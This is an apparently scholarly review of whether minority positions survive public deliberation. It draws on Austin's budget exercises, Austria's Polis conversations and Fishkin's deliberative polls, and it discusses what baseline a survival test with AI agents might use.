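On 1 May 2020, Austin, Texas, opened an online exercise in which residents could move money between eleven city services, including the police. They had to keep the total the same and couldn't cut any service by more than 5%. On 25 May, a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, and protests spread across the country. Daily responses in Austin rose from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000.

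| | City | 1–29 May | 29 May–6 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | 11% | 3% | 30% |
| Aged 65 or over | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| Renters | 50% | 36% | 66% |
| Black residents | 8% | 2% | 3% |
| Latinx residents | 33% | 18% | 20% |
| Wanted to cut the police budget | Unknown | 43% | 93% |
| The same, weighted by age | Unknown | 49% | 87% |

A researcher collecting minority positions from this exercise would have chosen the demand for police cuts in mid-May, but opposition to the cuts two weeks later.

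Weighting by age reduces the jump in support from 51 points to 38, and Gelauff and Goel found similar shifts when they weighted by home ownership or race. Most of the jump therefore has some other cause. Residents may have changed their minds, or those who already wanted cuts may have become much more likely to respond. Weighting can't distinguish between these explanations, because the census doesn't collect opinions on police funding.

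Gelauff and Goel looked for evidence in a second exercise, which the city held in 2021. Its 1,525 respondents resembled those of early May 2020 in age, income and housing, but 33% of them wanted a significant cut to the police budget, compared with 12% before the murder. In a follow-up survey, 40% said their ideal police force had become smaller over the past year or two, 25% said it had become larger, and 34% hadn't changed their minds. Gelauff and Goel conclude that opinion really did change.

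It probably did, but this evidence doesn't show by how much. The 2021 exercise asked a different question, no longer required a balanced budget, and came after the city had already cut police funding. In 2021, 46% wanted less money for the police, counting moderate cuts, which is hardly more than the 43% in May 2020. The follow-up had only 204 respondents, who had to remember what they used to think. Gelauff and Goel say that following the same people over several years would be more conclusive. The fall from 93% to 46% also suggests that turnout contributed a good deal to the peak, although some people who wanted cuts in 2020 may have been satisfied by 2021.

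### Open links and random selection in Austria and Taiwan

In 2022, 84 randomly selected citizens met over six weekends as Austria's national climate assembly. Between the fourth and fifth weekends, anyone in the country could use open links to vote on the assembly's draft ideas in five Polis conversations. Paice and Rausch, who helped run the conversations, describe them in *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public*. The country's largest tabloid put the vote on its front page, mayors and climate campaigners shared it, and assembly members sent the links to friends.

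Between 5,000 and 6,000 people took part. Google Analytics counted 6,267 users, about 3,500 of them (56%) in Vienna, where only about a fifth of Austrians live. The organisers collected no demographic data, so nobody can weight the votes by age, education or anything else.

Polis reported two groups in each conversation, and the larger one always favoured stronger climate measures. In the housing conversation, the groups had 904 and 357 members. Paice and Rausch warn that these sizes don't reflect the distribution of opinion in Austria, since people who wanted climate measures were probably more interested in taking part.

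An unrepresentative sample could reverse which side is in the minority. One statement proposed requiring owners to replace old heating systems with renewable ones. 64% of the larger group agreed, and 72% of the smaller group disagreed. If everyone in both groups voted on it, overall support was between 46% and 54%. If supporters were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, 50% support among those who voted would correspond to 33% in the population.

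Assembly members couldn't tell how representative the voters were, and many of the working groups concentrated on feedback from scientists instead. Paice and Rausch find this unfortunate, because they think the opinion groups indicate real clusters of opinion whatever their exact proportions. The votes show that some Austrians object to compulsory new heating. But Polis would have reported at least two groups in any case, and an assembly needs the proportions if it wants to know how much of the country will resist a measure.

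The random sample was better, but it wasn't a perfect cross-section either. Praprotnik, Ingruber and colleagues (2022) surveyed both the assembly members and the public for *Evaluation Report of the Austrian ‘Klimarat’*. The members were more worried about climate change, more interested in politics and more likely to have contacted a politician, presumably because people who care about the subject are less likely to decline an invitation. However, members and the public had similar opinions of the government's climate policy. Praprotnik and colleagues also found that 44% of the public still hadn't heard of the assembly when it ended, so hardly any of these people can have voted on its ideas.

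*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, a recent field study of vTaiwan, relied on a much smaller group of 104 online voters. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, and these voters were volunteers, as were those among them who also came to the meeting. Such a group is acceptable for studying how people's answers change when they meet and for finding genuine disagreements about AI regulation, but not for estimating the share of Taiwanese on either side. The roughly 450 people whom Taiwan's digital ministry recruited by random text message are a better basis for that estimate, though many recipients may have ignored the message.

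### Too few votes on each statement

Even a well-chosen sample gives imprecise results if few people vote on each statement. Suppose that an opinion group has 200 members and each of them votes on 14% of the statements, close to the median that Gelauff found in open-ended conversations. An average statement then gets 28 votes from the group. If half of them are in favour, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{28}} \approx 0.185$$

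or more than 18 points either way. If 6 of the 28 agree, which is 21%, the true share could be anywhere between about 10% and 40%. The position is still very likely to be a minority position within the group, but a test with ten agents might have to give it to one agent or to four. If 12 of the 28 agree, the range is 26% to 61%, so it isn't even clear that the position is in the minority.

Large conversations have this problem too. The Austrian conversation on housing had 1,504 voters, but they submitted 611 statements, and each statement received an average of about 130 votes. If members of both groups voted equally often, about 37 of those votes came from the smaller group, which gives a margin of error of 16 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 385 votes from the group on each statement. If each member voted on 14% of the statements, the group would need 2,750 members.

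A researcher who asks everyone about the same statement needs far fewer people to get the same precision. Researchers can therefore often do better by finding a position in a Polis conversation, then using a single question in a separate random survey to estimate what share of the population holds it. Polis users have already shown that the statement makes sense to people and that some reject it, so the survey only has to measure how many people do.

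### Missing people and repeat accounts

Weighting is unreliable for groups with few participants and impossible for groups with none. The age-weighted 49% for Austin in May 2020 comes from 642 responses, only about 22 of them from people aged 18 to 24. After weighting, those few people represent more than a tenth of the city. If they were unusual for their age, the weighted result may be less accurate than it looks.

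When a group is underrepresented, some of its positions may also not appear at all. Black residents made up 8% of Austin's population but 2% to 3% of respondents, and Black respondents were less likely than White respondents to support police cuts. A survey can undercount a view common in such a group, and a Polis conversation may never receive a statement that expresses it.

Language may also keep people from taking part. Latinx residents were under-represented throughout the Austin exercises, and made up only 10% of respondents in 2021, but these figures don't show whether language was a reason. Participants may also pass on a statement because they don't understand its wording. Translation can help, but a translated statement may express a slightly different position. Researchers who use translated statements should check whether people who read them in different languages voted differently.

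Some people may be counted more than once. Gelauff explains that each participant in the exported Polis data is a browser cookie, so someone who votes on a phone and then on a laptop, or who clears their cookies, can appear as two people. Organisers can require a login, but Polis is designed to favour easy access over identification. The voter counts for the five Austrian conversations add up to 11,137, about twice the number of people who took part, because many voted in more than one conversation.

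Repeat voting distorts small shares most. If three of the six agreements in the earlier example came from one person, the real count is 4 out of 26, or 15% instead of 21%. If all six came from one person, support falls to 1 out of 23, or 4%. In either case, someone still holds the position, if that person is sincere.

Participants in Austin only had to state that they lived in the city and pass a test meant to keep out bots. Gelauff and Goel therefore looked for repeat submissions by comparing written answers, browser details and internet addresses. They found that these varied too much for a few people to have produced the surge, and 95% of the addresses were in Texas. They couldn't entirely rule out that somebody had organised supporters to respond, and one post about the exercise got 700 retweets. Such a campaign can make the result even less representative of the city, even if it brings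 in hundreds of real people with real opinions.

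## Deliberative polls as a source of opinions before and after discussion

Unlike Polis, a deliberative poll records the opinions of a random sample of people before and after they discuss the questions. This can show what happens to minority positions when people argue about them. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the design, and much of the evidence about it comes from him and his collaborators.

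### How a deliberative poll works

A well-documented example is America in One Room, which brought US voters to a hotel in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe these steps:

1. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited registered voters from a nationally representative panel. 526 came to Dallas, and all but three stayed to the end.
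2. Before they saw any materials, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
3. They received a briefing with the best arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee had checked it.
4. The organisers assigned people at random to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Moderators took them through the competing arguments without revealing their own views.
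5. Each group agreed on questions, and panels of experts who disagreed with each other answered them in front of everyone.
6. Participants rated the same proposals again in a confidential survey.
7. A control group of 844 other voters took both surveys but got no briefing and no discussion.

Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants never vote or try to agree on a recommendation, and they don't have to tell their group what they have decided. This leaves less room for conformity, because someone who went quiet during the discussion can still give their original answer in the survey. The control group shows how far opinions would have moved without the discussion, though not every deliberative poll has one.

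All participants answer the same questions, so few answers are missing. In Dallas, nearly all 523 participants rated both proposals in any given pair, far more overlap than in a typical Polis conversation. A researcher can therefore define a minority by a combination of answers, such as supporting a wealth tax but opposing a $15 minimum wage, and count the people who held both positions.

But participants can only rate proposals that the organisers wrote, and their ratings don't include reasons. A deliberative poll also doesn't sort people into opinion groups, though this matters little given how Polis forms them.

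### Building a minority position from ratings

To turn ratings into a minority position, a researcher first has to decide which ratings count as holding it. The obvious rule is to count 6 or more as support, 4 or less as opposition, and 5 as neither. The researcher then calculates the share of people on each side, either in the whole sample or in a stated part of it, such as the members of one party. The wording of the position comes from the proposal, and arguments for it come from the briefing, though these are the experts' arguments and the people who gave the rating may have had others.

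The researcher can then use the second survey to calculate the position's retention. Fishkin and colleagues report percentages that allow this calculation for several positions that a minority of one party's members held at first. Support for some of these positions changed by some of the largest amounts of the weekend, so they are not typical.

| Position | Before | After | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
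| Republicans who want to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 23% | 62% | 2.7 |
| Democrats who don't support rejoining it | 34% | 12% | 0.35 |
| Republicans who want to keep DACA, which protects people brought to the US illegally as children | 36% | 61% | 1.7 |
| Democrats who don't support a $15 minimum wage | 18% | 41% | 2.3 |
| Republicans who want the government to fund a savings bond for every newborn | 15% | 5% | 0.33 |

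A retention of 2.7 looks like a triumph for the Republicans who supported the trade agreement from the start, but it doesn't show that any of them kept their view. If a share $b$ of a group held a position before the discussion and a share $a$ held it afterwards, the fraction of the original holders who still hold it lies between

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{a+b-1}{b}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\ \frac{a}{b}\right)$$

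For the trade agreement, the lower limit is zero, because 38% of Republicans didn't support it afterwards and the 23% who originally did could all be among them. This is very unlikely, but ruling it out requires the individual answers. The upper limit is more informative when a position shrinks. At most a third of the Republicans who originally supported the savings bond can have kept that view. The sample included about 120 Republicans, so the number who supported the bond fell from roughly 18 to roughly 6.

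The rule also doesn't account for how strongly people hold a position. Someone who moves from 10 to 6 still counts as a supporter, even though a smaller move from 4 to 6 counts as changing sides. Among Republicans who began at 10 on repealing the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law known as Obamacare, the average fell to 7.35. A count of supporters would miss much of that change, so a survival test based on ratings should report the average rating as well as the share of supporters.

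### Sunstein's law of group polarization

There is good reason to expect minorities to do badly in discussions. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) argues that deliberation tends to push a group towards a more extreme version of what its members already thought. For example, people who oppose the minimum wage are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to each other. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* illustrates the effect on a scale from zero to eight. A group whose median is six before the discussion will usually reach a judgment of seven, and a group whose median is three will usually reach two.

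Sunstein gives two explanations. When most members of a group lean one way, most of the arguments they hear support that side. People also compare themselves with those around them and adjust their opinions to fit in. Both would harm a minority position, since fewer people argue for it and its holders feel pressure to give it up.

The main illustration in Sunstein's *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men* is an experiment in Colorado. Liberals favoured an international treaty on global warming before they discussed it, and favoured it more strongly afterwards. Conservatives went from slightly negative to strongly opposed. The same happened with affirmative action. Sunstein adds that people with unusual or contrary positions can rarely change the minds of the other members of a small group.

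However, the Colorado groups were like-minded, so hardly anyone spoke for the other side. A deliberative poll mixes people at random and gives all of them the arguments for both sides, which should weaken both causes that Sunstein identifies.

Random assignment can leave someone who holds a minority position without an ally in their group. If 20% of participants hold a position, a group of 13 will have two or three holders on average, but about 18% of groups will have exactly one and 5% will have none. If only 5% hold it, about half of the groups will have no member who does. Because chance decides who is isolated, a researcher with the individual answers and group assignments could measure how much isolation matters by comparing lone holders with those who had allies. This comparison would be a close human counterpart to a test with one dissenting agent among five.

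### What happened in 372 small groups

The developers of deliberative polling have looked for such effects in 21 of their own polls, most of them in the United States and Britain. These polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and covered 139 issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each group's answers before and after discussion.

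Homogenization is the fall in the standard deviation of a group's opinions, $s_1 - s_2$, as they become more alike. Polarization is the movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale. Domination is the movement of that average towards the initial opinion of the group's more advantaged members, who in this analysis are men and people with more education or income. Each measure is negative when the change is in the opposite direction.

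| | Average size | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | −0.015 to 0.008, depending on the kind of advantage | 44.7% to 48.5% |

These effects are tiny. If two people in a typical group of twenty each moved a tenth of the scale towards the average, homogenization would be 0.015, which is more than the average in the data. Groups also moved away from the nearer extreme slightly more often than towards it, the opposite of what Sunstein's law predicts. But his law may still hold for like-minded groups, since the polls avoid the conditions he blames for polarization.

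Participants' opinions moved more than the small averages suggest. The average participant moved by 0.203, or about a fifth of the scale. The average for a whole sample moved by only 0.092, so more than half of the individual movement cancelled out. Some of the individual movement was probably noise, because people rarely answer a survey exactly the same way twice.

The analysts believe that deliberative polls avoid these effects partly because participants don't have to reach a joint decision, don't declare their final opinions and sit in randomly mixed groups. This is plausible, and if true, it would put minorities at a disadvantage in tests where agents have to agree on a statement. But all 21 polls share these features, so the data can't show which of them matter, if any.

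Low average homogenization and polarization don't show that minority positions survived the discussion. Suppose that in a group of twelve, nine people rate a proposal at 0.8 and three rate it at 0.4. After the discussion, the nine rate it at 0.6 and the three at 1. The group's average is still 0.7 and the standard deviation is still 0.17, so homogenization and polarization are both zero. Yet a quarter of the group opposed the proposal before the discussion, and nobody opposes it afterward.

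*Beyond Polarization* (2026) similarly argues that discussion can reorganise opinions in complex ways that standard measures of polarization may miss. It links these changes to participants selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments. The replication data for the 21 polls are in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive. If they include individual answers, a researcher could calculate how many people who held each minority position kept it.

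### Disagreement in a common order

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to counting minorities, because it reports how many people put each option first before and after discussion. It uses 13 issues from nine deliberative polls, six of which were about electricity in Texas. It examines whether discussion leads people to see the same structure in a question, even if they want different answers.

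One poll asked residents of greater New Haven how their towns should share property-tax revenue. The four options, in order, were full local control, voluntary agreements, state incentives and state requirements. Someone's preferences are single-peaked on this order if they have a favourite and like the other options less the further away they are from it in either direction. A person whose first choice is full local control and second choice is state requirements does not have single-peaked preferences.

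List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one common order. In New Haven, it rose from 51.5% before discussion to 80.3% after. Over all 13 issues, it rose by 10 points on average but barely changed on the three that had already received a lot of public attention. An increase helps majority voting because, if everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the same order, majorities can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

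The participants didn't agree more on which option was best. The measure of agreement that List and colleagues use adds up the squares of the options' shares of first choices:

$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\frac{n_j}{n}\right)^2$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of people who put option $j$ first, $n$ is the number who put any option first, and $k$ is the number of options. $A$ is 1 if everyone has the same favourite. After discussion, $A$ fell on nine of the 13 issues. Discussion gave people a clearer shared view of what they disagreed about but did not remove the disagreement.

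In the published counts, 43 options were each the first choice of a minority before the discussions, counting only people who had a first choice. All 43 were still someone's first choice afterwards. Their share had risen for 22 options, fallen for 20 and stayed the same for one.

| | First choice before | First choice after |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (SWEPCO poll): save energy instead of building power plants or buying electricity | 17% | 51% |
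| Texas (SWEPCO poll): build wind or solar plants | 69% | 29% |
| Australia: a president appointed by parliament | 21% | 64% |
| Australia: a directly elected president | 52% | 20% |
| Australia: keep the Queen | 28% | 16% |
| New Haven: end passenger flights at the local airport | 3% | 10% |

The counts rule out the idea that deliberation among people regularly wipes out minority positions, but they do not show that a minority position has an even chance of growing. When a leading option loses supporters, some other option has to gain them, as happened in Texas and Australia. Some of the growth also came from people who had just formed an opinion. In the SWEPCO poll, 149 of the 232 participants had a first choice before the weekend, compared with 224 afterwards.

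In New Haven, the minority whose rankings didn't fit the common order shrank from about 64 of the 132 participants before the discussion to about 26 afterwards. Someone with an unusual ranking may keep their first choice but reorder the other options so that their ranking is no longer unusual. A survival test that records only first choices would count this person's position as having survived.

The move towards a common order was larger among participants who knew more about the subject at the end (14.7 points, compared with 5.2 for the rest). List and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned something and didn't just copy the rankings of politicians they trusted. If so, some of the unusual rankings may have come from confusion rather than original thinking, and it isn't clear that a test should count their disappearance as a loss.

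### How long the changes last

Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided at the start on 26 of the 47 proposals in America in One Room. By the end of the weekend, their average ratings had moved closer together on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues count the change as significant on 20, compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly changed.

Partisans who had started at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all 26. That sounds more impressive than it is, because people at the end of a scale can only move in one direction, and anyone who chose an extreme answer partly by chance will tend to give a milder one next time. But this would have happened in the control group too, and the result remains significant after comparison with it. (Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, a popular summary, says that all 26 proposals showed significant depolarization. In the original paper,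 that is true only of the people who started at the extremes.)

Two parties can also converge while a minority inside one of them shrinks. The gap between the parties' averages on whether to admit fewer refugees fell from 3.75 to 2.33 points. Among Democrats, opposition rose from 58% to 75%, so the minority who didn't oppose the cut shrank from 42% to 25%. The gap narrowed because Republicans moved further in the same direction.

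Fishkin and colleagues say that they made every effort to balance the briefing, but that opinions shifted markedly towards sympathy for refugees and undocumented immigrants. It is hard to know how much of this shift to attribute to the briefing. The control group shows that something about the weekend caused it, but not whether a briefing by a different committee, with equally good arguments in a different order, would have had the same effect.

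Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again. They combined each person's ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after the weekend, the participants' scores had moved much of the way back to their starting point, and the lasting effect appeared to disappear when they were compared with the control group.

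Voting intentions differed much more. Shortly before the 2020 election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among the participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The follow-up attributes the difference to greater political engagement among the participants, who followed the campaign more closely and later knew more about politics. It found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups. Still, the effect is remarkably large for one weekend, given that the participants' opinions on policy had largely reverted.

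The reversion matters more for a survival test. A minority position that had disappeared by Sunday afternoon may have returned by the following summer, and one that had gained majority support may have lost it. The combined score doesn't show whether this happened to any particular position, or that participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects. Researchers who want to know how long a position survives need the ratings of each proposal in all three surveys.

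The follow-up argues that reversion doesn't undermine the purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Whether those opinions deserve more weight than earlier ones is a separate question.

### Deliberative polls on AI

Fishkin's team at Stanford, the Deliberative Democracy Lab, has also run polls about new technology, several of them with the companies that make it. Meta commissioned one on the metaverse, its plan for shared virtual spaces, which had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Meta's next forum was on generative AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on that forum and also covers participants' attitudes to technology and their use of AI chatbots. The lab also lists Taiwan's assembly on information integrity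 among its *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, so that event was a deliberative poll too.

A later forum dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. It took place in November 2025 with 503 participants from India and the United States, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta in the project. CIP advised the project, according to the lab's announcement, *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*.

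The most promising of these polls for a survival test may be one that was not about a company's product. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. Legal proposals are usually specific enough for people to accept or reject, and this poll had control groups. However, its samples were small, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. A position held by 20% of the Colorado participants would have about ten supporters, and retention would fall to 0.7 if three of them changed their minds and nobody else adopted the position.

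Before using any of these polls, a researcher should look for proposals that still divided people after the discussion, and ask the lab for each participant's answers and small-group assignment. Country averages show how far opinion moved, but not how many of the people who first held a position kept it.

The organisers also decide which positions a deliberative poll can record. For America in One Room, they took most of the subjects from an earlier survey of the public's priorities, and the proposals from presidential candidates and other policymakers. The guiding questions for the forum on AI agents were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should build such agents at all. Participants who think companies shouldn't can say so in their small group, but the data will include their position only if a survey question covers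 it.

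## Whether the opinion before deliberation is the right baseline

Retention takes the opinion people held before a discussion as the baseline, the opinion against which a survival test measures loss. That may seem the obvious choice, but it depends on three premises:

1. The holders formed their opinion independently of the group that later discusses it.
2. The opinion is one they really brought to the discussion.
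3. If fewer people hold the position afterwards, that is a loss.

If all three are true, a position that fell from 30% to 24% would have lost fewer than six points under a good procedure.

### Independence from the group

Polis voters read other participants' statements as they vote. Someone casting a fortieth vote has already read 39 other statements. Two people who started with the same views might vote differently on the same statement only because they had read different ones before it.

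In a deliberative poll, opinions can start to change weeks before anyone meets. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe the first deliberative poll, in which 301 people from a random British sample met in Manchester in 1994 to discuss crime. They count everything after the initial interview as part of the experiment, since many participants start following the news and talking to family and friends as soon as they have agreed to come. Some polls therefore add a second questionnaire at the start of the weekend meeting. As openDemocracy explains, comparing the first questionnaire with the last gives the effect of the whole exercise, while comparing the second with the last gives that of the weekend.

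If a position has 30% support at recruitment, 27% on arrival and 24% at the end, it has lost six points measured from recruitment or three measured from arrival. The figure on arrival is the closer match to the first opinion of AI agents that read a briefing before they state it.

Nobody's opinions are independent of everyone else's. Mansbridge (1994) says in *Using Power/Fighting Power* that people are partly the product of coercion by the families and communities that raised them. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that parties and interest groups manufacture the will of the people much as advertisers create demand. But the premise only requires that opinions be free of influence from the group whose effect the test measures. Polis votes meet this condition if the group consists of AI agents, because the voters never encountered those agents.

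### Whether people really held the opinion

Some survey answers don't express an opinion. People don't like to say that they don't know, so some pick an answer almost at random. McKinsey's *What the people think when they're really thinking* calls these answers phantom opinions. Luskin and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared answers that the same people gave two years apart. The answers looked much as they would if a small part of the sample always gave the same answer and a much larger part answered at random.

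Suppose that 100 people have to say whether a chatbot should put individual liberty or the common good first. Ten firmly favour liberty, 50 firmly favour the common good, and 40 have no opinion and pick at random each time they are asked. About 20 of those 40 will pick liberty, so its total support will be about 30%. If a researcher repeats the question the next day, support will still be about 30%, but about 10 of the original 30 supporters will now pick the common good. They will appear to have changed their minds, although they had no opinion on either day.

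If the 100 people then discuss the question and the 40 form real opinions, 14 of them for liberty, support falls from 30% to 24%. A survival test records this as a six-point loss, even though no firm supporter changed position.

Random answers also make minority positions look larger than they are. Liberty has 30% support among all respondents, but 17% among the 60 who have an opinion. Luskin and colleagues reject the theory that uninformed people's errors cancel out, leaving the overall distribution of opinion as it would be if everyone were well informed. The theory also fails in this example, because random answers to a two-option question split evenly, which pulls any minority's share towards 50%.

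A researcher can reduce the problem by offering "don't know" as an answer, or by asking the question twice before the discussion and counting only people who give the same answer both times. In the example, that would leave about 20 supporters, half of them firm.

Discarding the opinions of everyone who does badly on a factual quiz would be a mistake. A woman may know nothing about how a benefits agency's algorithm works and still know what happened when it stopped her payments. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues in *Social Difference as a Political Resource* that people in different social positions know different things about how society works, and that a public reaches better judgments when these people share what they know.

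### Preferences that fit what seems possible

A firm and well-informed opinion can still be a poor baseline if people have adjusted what they want to what they can get. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016) calls such preferences adaptive. In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox sees ripe grapes that he can't reach and declares them too green. If social choice considered only preferences, keeping the fox from the grapes would not wrong him, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he can't have them.

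The fox doesn't do this deliberately. The foreword to the book contrasts him with a Buddhist and says that, for Elster, adaptation is a drive that works "behind his back". LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* adds that Elster defines adaptive preferences only by how they came about. A preference can therefore be adaptive whether or not its holder is badly off.

A survey might ask whether people should have the right to request a human review of an AI system's decision about them. Some participants could say they don't need one because they are convinced that no official would listen. If they then learn during the discussion of a place where such reviews often succeed, they may decide they want the right after all. A survival test would record this as a loss for the position that nobody needs a review, although these people held it only because they had given up hope.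 The first survey would also have undercounted the people who want reviews, so a researcher who used its figures might give that position to too few agents.

Discussion can also create adaptive preferences. Someone outnumbered nine to one may sincerely stop wanting what the rest of the group will never agree to. In that case, their opinion from before the discussion is the better guide.

*Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) argues against Elster that people can adjust their desires to what is achievable and still be autonomous and rational. It seems sensible to stop wanting something that is truly impossible, but the mistake in the example was about what was possible. A researcher could look for such mistakes by asking people whether they would want a review if officials had to take it seriously, but a vote matrix doesn't contain that information.

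### Whether a fall in support is a loss

Even if everyone's first opinion was independent and real, a drop in support after deliberation may not mean that anything went wrong. In each of two hypothetical meetings, ten people discuss whether a company may train its chatbot on customers' messages. Three people say yes beforehand and one says yes afterwards, so retention is 0.33.

In one meeting, the three supporters believe the company deletes customers' names first. An expert shows them the contract, which says the company keeps the names, and two of them change their minds. In the other, nobody offers a new fact or argument. The chair goes round the table, seven people in a row say no, and two of the three supporters then say no as well.

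The two meetings have the same answers before and after deliberation, but only the second seems to have treated the minority badly. This suggests that a change of opinion is not a loss if people made it for good reasons. The principle is sound but hard to apply.

Being outnumbered can itself be a good reason to change one's mind. Suppose a factual question has two equally likely answers, and ten people judge it independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. If they split seven to three, the odds in favour of the seven are (0.6/0.4)⁴, or about five to one, and the three would be wise to reconsider. This argument fails if the seven copied each other, or if they are seven agents running on the same model and share its mistakes. It is also much less convincing for a question about values, such as how much liberty matters.

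New facts aren't always good reasons either, since an expert might show the group one alarming clause of the contract and leave out the next. Somebody then has to judge which reasons were good, and a judge who already agrees with the majority can use the principle to excuse almost any loss.

An easier question is whether the same people would have changed their minds if they had been in the majority when they heard the same arguments. The supporters who read the contract presumably would have, but those who only heard seven people say no would not have, because seven people would have been saying yes. Researchers can't rerun a meeting of real people with the numbers reversed, but they can with AI agents, and several experiments use this method to try to separate persuasion from conformity.

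### Considered judgement as the baseline

Another approach is to set up a discussion in which good reasons ought to win, and use the opinions people hold at the end as the baseline. Fishkin (2019) understands the deliberative poll this way in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*. Its result supports what he calls a hypothetical inference about what the whole population would conclude if it could consider the issue in depth under good conditions. His criteria include whether the sample was representative, whether participants had access to arguments on each side, whether they learned anything, whether the dialogue avoided distortions, and whether identifiable reasons explain the final opinions.

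On this view, a test that rewards a position for keeping its original supporters can reward ignorance. If people supported the chatbot company only because they were wrong about the contract, a procedure that keeps their support at 30% preserves their mistake. Fishkin also asks what the will of the people can mean once somebody has manipulated the public. A first opinion might reflect only which side spent more on advertising, and it is hard to see why AI agents should protect that.

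Fishkin includes opinion change among the criteria for judging a deliberation. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, reply that a discussion can just as legitimately clarify and strengthen the views people already had, provided they seriously considered others. A minority that hears every argument and keeps its position has also reached a considered judgement. Considered judgements may also be short-lived. Participants in America in One Room moved most of the way back to their old opinions within ten months.

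A more serious objection is that good conditions may not be equally good for everyone. Levine, who writes on civic studies, quotes the political scientist Lynn Sanders. Her article "Against Deliberation" (1997) argues that deliberation asks for talk that is rational, contained and focused on a shared problem, which implicitly excludes people who speak with passion or for a particular interest. Sanders says better rules of argument wouldn't be enough to fix this, because a group may ignore some people however good their reasons are, and good reasons can't counter prejudice if nobody listens to them.

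Iris Marion Young called this internal exclusion. As Chambers (2007) explains in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, the excluded people are in the room, but others give less weight to what they say because of how they say it. Young objected to treating calm speech as neutral, since powerful people can present their own interests calmly. She also thought that stories, passion and rhetoric can help people understand each other, so a group that dismisses them is unfair and may also understand its members less well.

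Levine takes these concerns seriously but points out that powerful people often don't give reasons. An autocrat can say "because I said so", while the people he rules demand an explanation. A norm that everyone must give reasons can therefore protect a minority, even if it favours lawyers over people who never learned to argue like them. Advantaged members dominate deliberative polls little on average, but some groups may still have ignored one or two people with an unusual position.

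If Sanders and Young are right about a particular discussion, the considered judgement may leave out a minority position only because the people who held it didn't speak in the expected way.

### Letting the minority talk among themselves first

One remedy is to let the people who hold a minority position discuss it among themselves first. Political theorists call such a group an enclave. Mansbridge, who is closely associated with the idea, argues that threats and force shouldn't interfere with the better argument, but this interference is hard to prevent when one side has most of the power. Her remedy is for less powerful people to alternate between enclaves, where they develop their ideas with each other's encouragement, and more hostile settings, where they test them.

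The opinion that a minority reaches in an enclave, where its members deliberate among themselves, is an attractive baseline. A first survey records what scattered individuals say before they have met anyone who agrees with them. They may have good arguments that none of them has yet put together, and in a mixed group they may stay silent. A test that starts from the survey therefore compares a majority's well-rehearsed case with a minority's first attempt. An enclave also provides a coherent text and the holders' own reasons, which a source position needs and a vote matrix lacks.

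Karpowitz and colleagues tried this in Silicon Valley in 2006, where more than 40 cities were planning a wireless broadband network. They recruited 12 people, all from groups with little access to broadband at home, such as people with low incomes, disabled people and rural residents. Over three weekends, the panel studied the issue and questioned 11 experts. The members agreed that local governments should commission and control the networks and private companies should build and run them. They also recommended subsidised computers, training, and access for people who don't speak English. Karpowitz and colleagues conclude that members of such panels can become better informed and consider a range of views, and that outsiders can accept the results as legitimate.

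The case is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen if the 30 supporters of liberty in the earlier example met alone. Karpowitz and colleagues distinguish enclaves whose members share an opinion, a position in society or an identity. Their panel members shared a position in society, as members of underserved groups, and the organisers excluded anyone from an organisation that had already taken a public stance on municipal broadband. People who hold a minority position share an opinion by definition, and may have nothing else in common. Sunstein would expect them to talk each other into a more extreme view.

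Suppose the 30 supporters rate the importance of liberty at 7 out of 10 on average in the survey, rise to 9 after meeting on their own, and return to 7 after talking to everyone else. Their final rating is the same as in the survey but two points lower than after the enclave. Whether that drop matters depends on whether they rose to 9 because they discovered better arguments or only because they heard fewer objections. Karpowitz and colleagues warn against assuming that the more extreme view is worse, because calling for the abolition of slavery in the United States was an extreme position in the early 1800s.

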